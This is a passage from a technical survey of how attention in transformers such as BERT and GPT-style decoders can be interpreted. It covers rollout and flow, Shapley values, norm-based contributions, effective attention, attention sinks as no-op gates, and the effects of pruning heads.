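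Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection by convention, without measuring it. After one layer, it always attributes at least half of a token's vector to that token's own input, while Brunner and colleagues measured a median share of 30.6%. The path that follows the residual connection through all 12 layers has a weight of only $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%. The gradient measure and rollout define contributions differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but BERT doesn't guarantee that the true split is equal in every layer.

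Averaging the 12 matrices of a layer into one also makes a previous-token head indistinguishable from a direct-object head, so the study describes how information moves through a model rather than cataloguing its heads. Abnar and Zuidema did describe a way to trace one head, which is to use that head's own matrix in its layer and combine the heads in all the layers below. If $W_2$ in the example belonged to a single head, multiplying it by $A_1$ would give that head's output for the first token as 42% from the first word and 58% from the second. This method could be used to catalogue heads by the words they draw on, but Abnar and Zuidema did not make such a catalogue.

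Later methods include more of the layer. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, measured the interactions between tokens across the whole attention block, including the residual connection and normalisation, then combined these measurements across layers. Their method gave more faithful explanations of predictions than gradient-based methods did. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the analysis to the whole encoder layer with a score called Value Zeroing.

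### The pull of the first token in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema warned that their methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. Suppose a decoder's input has two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, and the second splits its attention evenly between the two. With the residual connection included, the second token keeps 0.75 of its own vector in each layer and takes 0.25 from the first. After 12 layers, rollout attributes $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, of the second token to itself and the other 97% to the first token, even though the second token attends equally to both in every layer.

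Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this. They studied simplified decoders with one head per layer and no residual connections, in which the product of the attention matrices determines how much each input token contributes. Under mild conditions on the model's weights, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't stop it. If all tokens can attend to a fixed set of opening tokens, the weight concentrates on those tokens instead.

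Wu and colleagues regard this as a cause of real position bias in language models rather than a flaw in a measuring tool, but it can be both. The product describes the actual mixing in a model without residual connections, but only estimates it in an ordinary decoder, where it may overstate the pull towards the first token.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, proposed correcting flow by dividing each token's flow by a factor that depends on the token's position. The correction was meant to give every input token the same score when all attention weights in a decoder are equal. They also computed flows for single heads, assuming that heads tend to keep similar tasks from layer to layer. They advised caution with these results, because every head receives information from all heads in the layers below.

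### Does flow divide the credit fairly?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) asked whether flow has a firmer theoretical basis than raw attention. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, they connected flow with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives the average amount by which they raise the payoff when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. For a language model, the players could be the input tokens.

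They proved that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values if some tokens receive more attention than others. The weights from each attending token sum to 1, so each token would add the same amount to the payoff and get the same credit. The same reasoning applies to rollout, whose rows also sum to 1.

Scores from removing one word at a time, such as blank-out, almost always fail too. If two words carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either leaves the output the same, so both score zero. This is also a weakness of the verb-number test, which uses blank-out scores as the standard.

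Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that flow succeeds when all the players are in one layer and the payoff is the total flow. Their proof assumes that blocking the flow through one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger and colleagues showed that this assumption is false, because tokens in one layer can share the same limited capacity elsewhere in the network.

The problem appears in the two-layer example, where the flow is 0.9 with the first input word alone and 0.7 with the second alone, but only 1.0 with both, because the top token's pipes can't carry more.

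| Order of joining | Added by the first word | Added by the second word |
|---|---|---|
| First word, then second | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second word, then first | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Abnar and Zuidema's method gives 0.9 and 0.7, but the Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.4. Metzger and colleagues avoided this mismatch by computing a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum of these flows. The flows are then Shapley values by construction, a correspondence they called trivial.

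Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposal to compute a single flow for the whole network has another difficulty. The maximum flow often isn't unique, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) pointed out in *Generalized Attention Flow*. In the example, a total of 1.0 can reach the two input words as 0.9 and 0.1, as 0.3 and 0.7, or as anything in between, so two correct algorithms could rank the words in opposite orders. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht proposed adding a penalty that rises steeply as the flow through a pipe approaches the pipe's limit. This leaves exactly one best flow, and they proved that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

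Even then, the guarantee covers only how the flow is divided. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky noted that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also replaced the attention weights with their gradients, or with the product of weights and gradients, which connects the capacities to the model's output. One of their variants beat existing methods in most of their tests on text classification.

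### Comparisons with methods that use the prediction

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, criticised rollout for producing the same scores for a given input whichever answer a researcher wants to explain. Rollout also can't distinguish a word that supports an answer from one that counts against it, because attention weights are never negative.

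Their alternative replaces rollout's averaged attention matrix. They start from the model's output and pass a fixed amount of relevance backwards through every layer. In each layer, they multiply the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient for the chosen answer, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then add the identity matrix and multiply the layers' matrices together, as in rollout.

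They compared the methods mainly on ViT, an image classifier built like BERT whose tokens are small squares of an image. In one test, they erased the pixels that a method ranked highest and measured ViT's accuracy, averaged over different amounts of erasure, so a lower score is better. In another, they checked how well a method's scores picked out the object in the picture.

| Method | Accuracy after erasing top pixels (%) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background (%) |
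|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in the last layer | 24.0 | 67.8 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 73.5 |
| Chefer et al. | 17.0 | 79.7 |
| Chefer et al., last layer only | 18.0 | 78.3 |

Rollout clearly improves on raw attention here, which supports tracing attention through the layers. But the last row suggests that using gradients and relevance scores matters more, since they beat rollout even without multiplication across layers. Chefer and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify the verdict, and their method again matched those passages better than rollout did. That test measures agreement with people, who may base their verdicts on different words than the model does. Chefer and colleagues didn't test flow because it was too slow.

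The method used to erase pixels can also affect such comparisons. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested pairs of classifiers and explanation methods on maps of defects in silicon wafers. When they replaced important pixels with zeros, a small ViT explained by rollout scored 0.211, while three other networks explained by a gradient method scored 0.432 to 0.525 (lower is better here too). When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed. A method that only observes how the output responds to random masks scored about 0.1 for every network in the zero-fill test, better than rollout. Blank-out involves a similar choice, because researchers could delete or replace a word instead of marking it as unknown.

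Rollout failed most clearly when Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, tested it on the decoder GPT-J with questions about passages from SQuAD. Their own method, AtMan, weakens the attention scores for one input token in every head and layer, then measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. In this test, precision is the share of a method's total score that falls on the words of the answer.

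| Method | Precision on SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 23.1 |
| Chefer et al. | 72.7 |
| AtMan | 73.7 |

Rollout does better than chance: an answer has 3.4 tokens on average and a passage about 153, so evenly spread scores would give a precision of about 2%. It still does much worse than the two methods that use the model's output. On images, it gave large false scores to the last two patches, and Deiseroth and colleagues thought the decoder's one-way attention might be the cause. They adapted rollout by adding the answer to the prompt and collecting attention only from the answer's positions. They describe no correction for the number of tokens that each position can attend to, which Abnar and Zuidema had said a decoder would need. The result is therefore evidence against using rollout on decoders without this correction, and weaker evidence about encoders like BERT.

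### What rollout measures in a deep model

In an encoder, no token has a built-in advantage, but multiplying many attention matrices has another effect. Each multiplication averages the rows of the matrix below it, so the rows grow more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix:

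$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no attended token in common. In the two-layer example, the rows of the rollout matrix are (0.51, 0.49) and (0.315, 0.685), so the coefficient is 0.195. For $A_1$ alone it is 0.3.

Biccari and colleagues trained encoders with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 health measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. In the deeper models, rollout therefore gives every token nearly the same weights over the inputs. It can rank the inputs overall, but it no longer shows which inputs each token draws on.

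Much of this convergence may come from the formula. If all tokens in a layer had the same attention weights, the residual connection's weight of 0.5 would halve the coefficient at each layer. That would give 0.125, 0.00049 and 0.00000095 at the three depths, close to the measured values. BERT has many diagonal heads, whose rows differ from one another, so its rows may converge more slowly.

The formula alone doesn't produce the overall ranking. In models with random weights, the common row differed from equal shares by a total of only 0.018, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models. Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout's ranking of the measurements with gradient-based estimates of their effect on the prediction. On average, the two methods shared between half and about three quarters of their top six measurements, but the rank correlation across all 72 was close to zero. Biccari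 and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention combines across layers, not as an explanation of the model's output.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows a related problem with rollout, which it plots for two texts in BERT-base, two other encoders and three decoders. In all six models, rollout concentrates on a few unimportant tokens, as in an attention sink, and the plots for the two texts are hard to tell apart.

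## What an attention weight leaves out

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector before adding the result to a token, but the attention matrix shows only the weight. Rollout and flow, like most of the studies before them, ignore these vectors and treat a large weight as a large contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the vectors matter in BERT. Brunner and colleagues found that, on long texts, very different weights can give exactly the same output.

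### Weight times vector

A head sums its weighted value vectors $v_j$ and multiplies the total by the output projection $W^O$. Multiplying each value vector by $W^O$ first and summing afterwards gives the same result, so the head's output for token *i* is

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is token *j*'s input vector to the layer. The product $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ contains everything the head takes from token *j*, so Kobayashi and colleagues, in their norm-based analysis, measure the token's contribution by the length of this product, which is the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$.

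Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "dogs" a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 1. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives contributions of 0.08 and 0.2. "Dogs" therefore contributes two and a half times as much as [SEP], even though [SEP] would have the darker cell in the attention matrix.

The researchers measured both factors in BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues used. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, so for many tokens the weight alone is a fair guide. But in head 2-4, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

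They then computed the rank correlation between weight and length for each kind of token:

| Attended token | Correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Comma or period | −0.25 |
| Any other token | −0.06 |

The more attention [SEP] gets, the shorter its vector tends to be, and the two effects largely cancel out. When the researchers redrew Clark et al.'s layer-by-layer plot using contributions instead of weights, special tokens and punctuation generally contributed little despite their large weights.

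[SEP] receives over half of the attention in the middle layers, but its vector is short, so the heads don't necessarily get most of their information there. The no-op hypothesis, in which heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply, requires this combination of a large weight and a short vector. Clark et al.'s 2019 gradient test did not show whether the vector was short or the loss was insensitive to it, and the measured lengths favour the first explanation. They also count against the idea that heads retrieve stored information from [SEP], since a head that did so would be unlikely to shrink what it retrieves.

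Vector length also varies among ordinary words. Words that are rarer in BERT's training data tend to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but a word's frequency has almost no relation to its average attention weight (0.06). BERT apparently reduces the influence of common words through their shorter vectors, an effect that attention matrices don't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues used the attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word each English word translates, then compared the guesses with alignments made by people. Guesses based on contributions were more accurate than guesses based on weights.

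Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each weighted vector has length 0.5, but their sum, the head's output, is zero.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose three tokens have the one-number values 0, 1 and 2. These three rows of weights all give an output of 1:

| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
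| (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.25×0 + 0.5×1 + 0.25×2 = 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5×0 + 0×1 + 0.5×2 = 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×2 = 1 |

The second row gives the middle token no weight and the third gives it all the weight, yet both produce the same output. The rows differ by multiples of (1, −2, 1). Adding such a multiple doesn't change the sum of the weights, and it doesn't change the output because 1×0 − 2×1 + 1×2 = 0.

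Brunner and colleagues proved that real heads have the same freedom on long texts. Let *T* be the matrix with the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ as its rows. A change δ to one row of attention weights leaves the output the same if

$$\delta\, T = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0$$

The transformed vectors have 768 numbers, but the head computes them from value vectors with only $d_v = 64$ numbers, so the first condition amounts to at most 64 independent equations. The second condition adds one more. The *n* weights can therefore change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions while meeting both conditions, which is 63 directions for a text of 128 tokens.

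The new weights must also be positive. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. If some weights are nearly zero, the step may have to be tiny.

### Which alternatives a head can produce

This proof takes the weights as given and derives the output from them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that it leaves out how a head computes the weights. The weights come from dot products of queries and keys, and a head whose keys have 64 numbers each can't produce every possible attention matrix for a longer text.

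If the keys and values stay fixed, a head can change a row of attention weights only by changing the 64 numbers in the query. The head's output also has 64 numbers, so a small change to the weights made this way usually changes the output. Any other weights that give the same output would have to be substantially different or come from different keys.

The table of scores before the softmax has a rank (the number of rows that aren't combinations of other rows) of at most the key size. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder on film reviews. For reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices per review that gave the same output, then calculated the scores each matrix would need. Every resulting score table had a rank equal to the number of tokens, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives.

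But they built the alternatives from random combinations, and a random table nearly always has full rank. The experiment therefore shows only that reachable alternatives are rare, and Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves concluded that the weights still aren't guaranteed to be unique. They recommended smaller keys, or value vectors at least as long as the longest text. Neither change reduced accuracy in their small models. The ordinary design's accuracy on film reviews was 88.4% with one-number keys and 80.3% with 64-number keys.

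Their reply is relevant to which weights a trained head could have had, but it doesn't justify reading weights as contributions. Even if a head can produce only one attention matrix, part of that matrix may have no effect on the output.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing that part. All changes δ with δ*T* = 0 together form the null space of *T*. Any attention matrix *A* splits into a part inside the null space, which the multiplication by *T* turns into zero, and a part at right angles to it. The second part is the effective attention:

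$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{\text{null space}}(A), \qquad A^{\perp} T = A\,T$$

In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, all three rows of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). It gives the right output, since 0.2×1 + 0.4×2 = 1. But it sums to 0.6 instead of 1, and in other cases some entries are negative.

The example also shows why effective attention shouldn't be taken for a head's "true" attention. The original weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give the middle token twice the weight of the last, and effective attention reverses that ratio. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives the same output, so it tends to put more weight on tokens with long vectors. It depends only on the output and the vectors, so any other information in the original weights is lost.

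On Clark et al.'s Wikipedia data, the peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers vanished under effective attention. The peak for punctuation in the last layers also vanished, although periods and commas still received more attention than [CLS] or [SEP]. In one head in layer 4, the original weights fell mostly on special tokens and near the diagonal, while effective attention showed a link between the verb "make" and a pronoun 48 positions away. The researchers warned against drawing much from a single example.

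The disappearing peak agrees with the norm-based result, but the two methods can disagree on shorter texts. For texts of up to 64 tokens, the null space normally contains only zero, so effective attention equals ordinary attention. If [SEP] has a short but nonzero vector, its full peak would remain in effective attention, while its contribution in the norm-based analysis would still be small. A no-op head could therefore look different in effective attention on a 60-token text and a 120-token text, although its behaviour had not changed.

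### The five patterns reclassified

Sun and Marasović ran Kovaleva et al.'s classifier on ordinary and effective attention for five GLUE tasks. Each cell gives a pattern's share under ordinary attention, then under effective attention.

| Task | Vertical (%) | Diagonal (%) | Vertical + diagonal (%) | Block (%) | Heterogeneous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 → 11.5 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
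| MRPC | 31.8 → 13.0 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 27.9 → 5.1 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| STS-B | 35.5 → 13.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

Vertical patterns become much rarer in every task except SST-2, as expected if most attention to [SEP] has no effect. Diagonal patterns become more common in every task, probably because some diagonals were hidden behind a vertical stripe. The heterogeneous share, which Kovaleva and colleagues treated as an upper bound on the share of heads that capture richer structure, changes little except in STS-B. The ordinary shares for RTE and QNLI are almost identical, which may be a copying error.

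The sharp rise in blocks is harder to trust. MRPC inputs average only 58 tokens, and the two kinds of attention should be the same for most of them. Such a large shift suggests the researchers padded short inputs to their maximum of 128 tokens. Padding tokens have value vectors too, so the projection could move weight onto them and create a block unrelated to sentences. The classifier was also trained on ordinary attention matrices, which have no negative entries.

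Sun and Marasović also examined the final layer's [CLS] row. Under ordinary attention, [SEP] was among the two most attended kinds of token in every task except QNLI. Under effective attention, it was among the top two only in SST-2, and more of the weight went to nouns, verbs and pronouns.

However, attention to [CLS] hardly changed. It had vanished in the layer-4 head from the earlier study, and [CLS] contributed little in norm-based analysis. Because the methods disagree about [CLS], the case for treating it as a no-op token is weaker than the case for [SEP], on which they agree.

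### What a no-op costs

If attention to [SEP] is a way of doing nothing, a head given a simpler way to do nothing should behave differently. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) tested this in *Quantizable Transformers* while working on storing a network's numbers in 8 bits, which saves memory and energy. This works badly when a few internal values, called outliers, are far larger than the rest, because the 256 levels that 8 bits allow then have to cover a huge range.

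In the late layers of a fine-tuned BERT-base, over 97% of the outliers occurred at [SEP], periods and commas. The researchers traced many of them to a head that gave almost all its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small. In some inputs, the head gave part of its attention to other words and so updated only some tokens.

The outliers follow from the softmax, which can make a weight small but never zero. For one [SEP] token to receive 99% of the attention in a 128-token text, its score has to exceed the others by 9.4. For 99.9% the gap is 11.8, and for 100% it would be infinite. Training keeps pushing the gap wider. The previous layer has to produce very large values because a normalisation step shrinks them before the head receives them.

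Bondarenko and colleagues tried two remedies. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so a weight can be exactly zero. Their gated attention multiplies the head's output for each token by a learned number between 0 and 1, which can switch the head off directly. They trained BERT-base and a small decoder, OPT, from scratch with each version. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better, but the figures for the two models aren't comparable.

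| Model | Attention | Largest value | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Standard | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT | Clipped softmax | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |

In BERT, both remedies removed most of the outliers without hurting predictions. This is stronger evidence for the no-op hypothesis than any measurement of a trained model, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect largely disappeared. The clipped softmax made 8-bit OPT worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

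### Attention sinks in decoders

Decoders have no [SEP] token in BERT's sense, but Vig and Belinkov had already noticed in 2019 that GPT-2 gives most of its attention to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They wanted to run decoders on endless text while storing keys and values only for recent tokens. The decoder Llama-2-13B failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out of storage. The researchers tested it on a book of 65,000 tokens:

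| Tokens in storage | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first tokens with line breaks works almost as well as keeping the original words, so the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues gave the same basic explanation as Clark et al.: the weights have to sum to 1, so unneeded attention has to go to some token. In a decoder, the first token is convenient because all later tokens can attend to it. Xiao and colleagues also plotted BERT's attention for one sentence and saw [SEP] in the same role in most layers.

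The collapse is consistent with the no-op reading. Removing a token that adds nothing can still do harm, because the softmax makes the remaining weights grow until they sum to 1. In the vertical "dogs bark" matrix from the first section, "bark" gives 0.85 of its attention to [SEP], whose value vector is zero, and the head's output is (0.28, 0.14). Without [SEP], the output becomes (1.87, 0.93), nearly seven times as large. A head that added almost nothing now adds a strong, irrelevant signal, and many other heads do the same, which Clark et al.'s gradient test could not have revealed.

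### What makes a token a sink

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained dozens of small decoders to find which conditions produce sinks. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received, on average, more than 0.3 of each token's attention. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this condition on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it gets a high score, but its value vector is unusually short.

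In one set of experiments, each head of a 60-million-parameter model had an extra key vector, value vector or both that belonged to no token. In another, the softmax was replaced with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores.

| Attention in each head | Sink on first token (% of heads) | Sink on extra key (% of heads) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
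| Standard | 18.2 | – | 3.73 |
| Extra key, value fixed at zero | 0.0 | 73.3 | 3.72 |
| Extra key, long fixed value | 25.9 | 1.5 | 3.71 |
| Extra value only | 17.5 | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4 | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2 | – | 3.74 |

The second and third rows come close to testing the no-op hypothesis directly. The sink moves from the first token to the extra key when that key carries no content, and moves back when the key comes with a long vector that would disturb the output. The last two rows show that the sum-to-one rule matters, because sinks almost vanish without it and return when it is restored. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, though the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

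Xiao and colleagues tested a variant that adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which acts like an extra token with a score fixed at 0 and a value vector of zeros. Their model still relied on the first tokens, so an extra slot in the softmax isn't enough if heads can't adjust its score. A learned key makes the score adjustable, because each token's query can then raise or lower its attention to the sink.

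### Why a model would need to do nothing

These studies explain how a sink lets a head do nothing, but not why so many heads do nothing so often. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argued that sinks protect a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. Repeated attention makes the tokens' vectors more alike, as the convergence of rollout in deep encoders suggested. They derived an upper limit on how much changing one input token can affect another token's final vector. The limit depends on the attention weights along all paths between the two tokens, and a head that attends to the sink adds little to those paths.

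If the argument is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Small decoders of about 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on 128-token texts, but many when trained on longer texts.

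BERT fits the second prediction poorly. Bondarenko and colleagues trained their BERT-base, a model of similar size, on texts of at most 128 tokens, and it still developed no-op heads and large outliers. Long texts may therefore encourage sinks in decoders but not be needed for sinks to form in encoders. The small decoders also had limited training, and Barbero and colleagues suspected that more training would have sharpened the sinks.

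They also tested mixing directly in Gemma 7B, another decoder, by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start token, which normally serves as the sink. This may be evidence that the sink normally limits the spread, but it could also be a symptom of Gemma malfunctioning without the token. When they removed the start token from a small model that had always seen it in training, the loss jumped from 2.69 to 7.56.

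Clark et al. proposed that a head attends to [SEP] when its own function doesn't apply, and one head in Gemma's first layer closely matches this account. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the start token. Apostrophes have the longest value vectors in this head and the start token has the shortest. Barbero et al. compared the head to an "if-else" statement and called attending to the start token an approximate no-op. They add a different reason for this behavior, which is that the model as a whole benefits from having many inactive heads. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that does nothing also mixes no information between tokens.

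### Sinks as gates

Work from 2026 has made the connection between sinks and gates exact. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* argues from theory that some tasks that require a model to respond to a trigger also require a sink.

Gemma's apostrophe head does a job of this kind. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding a learned sink with no value vector is the same as multiplying ordinary attention by a gate. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be a token's scores for the other tokens, *Z* the sum of their exponentials and *b* the score of the sink. The weight on token *j* is then

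$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^{b}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}} = \alpha_j \cdot \sigma(\ln Z - b)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight without the sink and σ is the sigmoid. The last factor is the gate. It is close to 1 when some token has a score well above *b*, and close to 0 when none does. The same algebra applies to [SEP] if its value vector is zero. In the "bark" row, a weight of 0.85 on [SEP] amounts to a gate of 0.15 on everything else.

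This explains why explicit gates can replace sinks. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Qiu and colleagues found that a 15-billion-parameter model gave an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token. They found that adding gates cut this to 4.8%. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) likewise describes the first-position sink as a gate that deactivates certain heads.

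In large models, a learned sink doesn't always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a learned sink to each head, and in some heads it absorbed most of the unneeded attention. In others, the first token remained the main sink, and the final design omits the learned sink. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, by contrast, an extra key took over completely.

Sinks also appear in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens and don't need to work from left to right. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sinks in these models move around, often landing on mask tokens or white space, but always on the token with the smallest norm. Giving the models one fixed sink token improved their performance. As in BERT, the sink doesn't have to be the first token, which suggests that a small norm matters more than position in making a token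 a sink.

The main evidence against a purely inert sink comes from models that process images. Some vision transformers gather information about the whole image in a few background patches that attract a lot of attention. According to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that combine images and text holds structured, global information and influences the text they produce. Clark and colleagues rejected a similar explanation for [SEP], that it stores information. A sink in one of these models may therefore do more than switch heads off, whereas [SEP] in BERT can do little more than that because its measured vectors are short.

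## What happens when heads are removed or their weights changed

A head's weights and vectors show what it adds to each token, but not whether the model's output depends on that addition. Later layers may not use it, or another head may supply the same information. Researchers test this by removing the head or changing its weights and measuring how the output changes. Which heads seem to matter depends partly on the method they use.

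### Equal weights, zero output and learned gates

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by giving all *L* tokens of the input the same weight, 1/*L*, so that it outputs a plain average. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed the output altogether. They multiplied each head's projected output $y^{(h)}$ by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 for a working head and 0 for a removed one, so the heads of a layer together add

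$$\sum_h \xi_h\, y^{(h)}$$

to each token. The two "dogs bark" heads from the first section react very differently to these changes:

| Head | Normal output for "bark" | With equal weights | With zero output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | (1.66, 0.93) | (1, 0.75) | (0, 0) |
| Vertical, on [SEP] | (0.28, 0.14) | (1, 0.75) | (0, 0) |

Zeroing the previous-word head changes its output by a distance of 1.90, while zeroing the [SEP] head changes its output by only 0.31. Making the attention weights equal instead changes the outputs by 0.68 and 0.94 respectively, so the [SEP] head changes more. A head that normally adds almost nothing can therefore look unimportant when it is zeroed but important when its weights are made equal. Guan and colleagues saw the same contrast when they disabled BERT-large's vertical heads in both ways.

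Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to drop. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, the same for every input, and added a penalty for open gates to the loss of a translation model:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A larger λ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed. The encoder's other parameters also kept training, so the remaining heads could adapt. Unlike masking, which tests what a finished model can lose without further training, this method therefore identifies the heads a model can learn to do without.

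### Disabling heads in fine-tuned BERT

For each of the seven GLUE tasks they tested, Kovaleva and colleagues found heads that raised the score when disabled. The largest gain from disabling one head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score on average. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points, but on QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

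These gains are better evidence that BERT loses little when one head attends equally to every token than that its heads do harm. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a gain of 3.2 points is nine more correct answers, and a test of 144 heads or 12 layers on the same examples will probably find one whose disabling raises the score by chance. The average gain from disabling random heads avoids this selection problem, but all the comparisons for a task use the same intact model, whose score may have been slightly low by chance.

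None of the tasks depended on the two FrameNet heads. The STS-B and RTE models relied instead on head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2, which attend strongly to words that occur in both sentences of the input. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that comparing the sentences word by word is probably a good strategy for these tasks. A model that can succeed this way has little need for semantic roles, such as who bought what from whom, so the FrameNet heads might still matter for a task that depends on those roles.

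### How many heads a model can lose

Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, and from an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The translation model scored 36.05 with all its heads. Of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, only eight changed the score significantly when removed alone, and four of those removals improved it. The largest drop from removing one head was 0.53 points.

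They also reduced one layer at a time to its best head. BERT's accuracy never fell by more than 0.96 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Most layers of the translation model also worked with one head, but doing this to the last layer that connects the decoder to the encoder lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU. The other layers kept all their heads in each test, so the results don't show that BERT could work with only 12 heads, one per layer.

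To remove heads from all layers together, the researchers ranked them by how strongly the loss *L* responds to the mask, averaged over inputs *x*:

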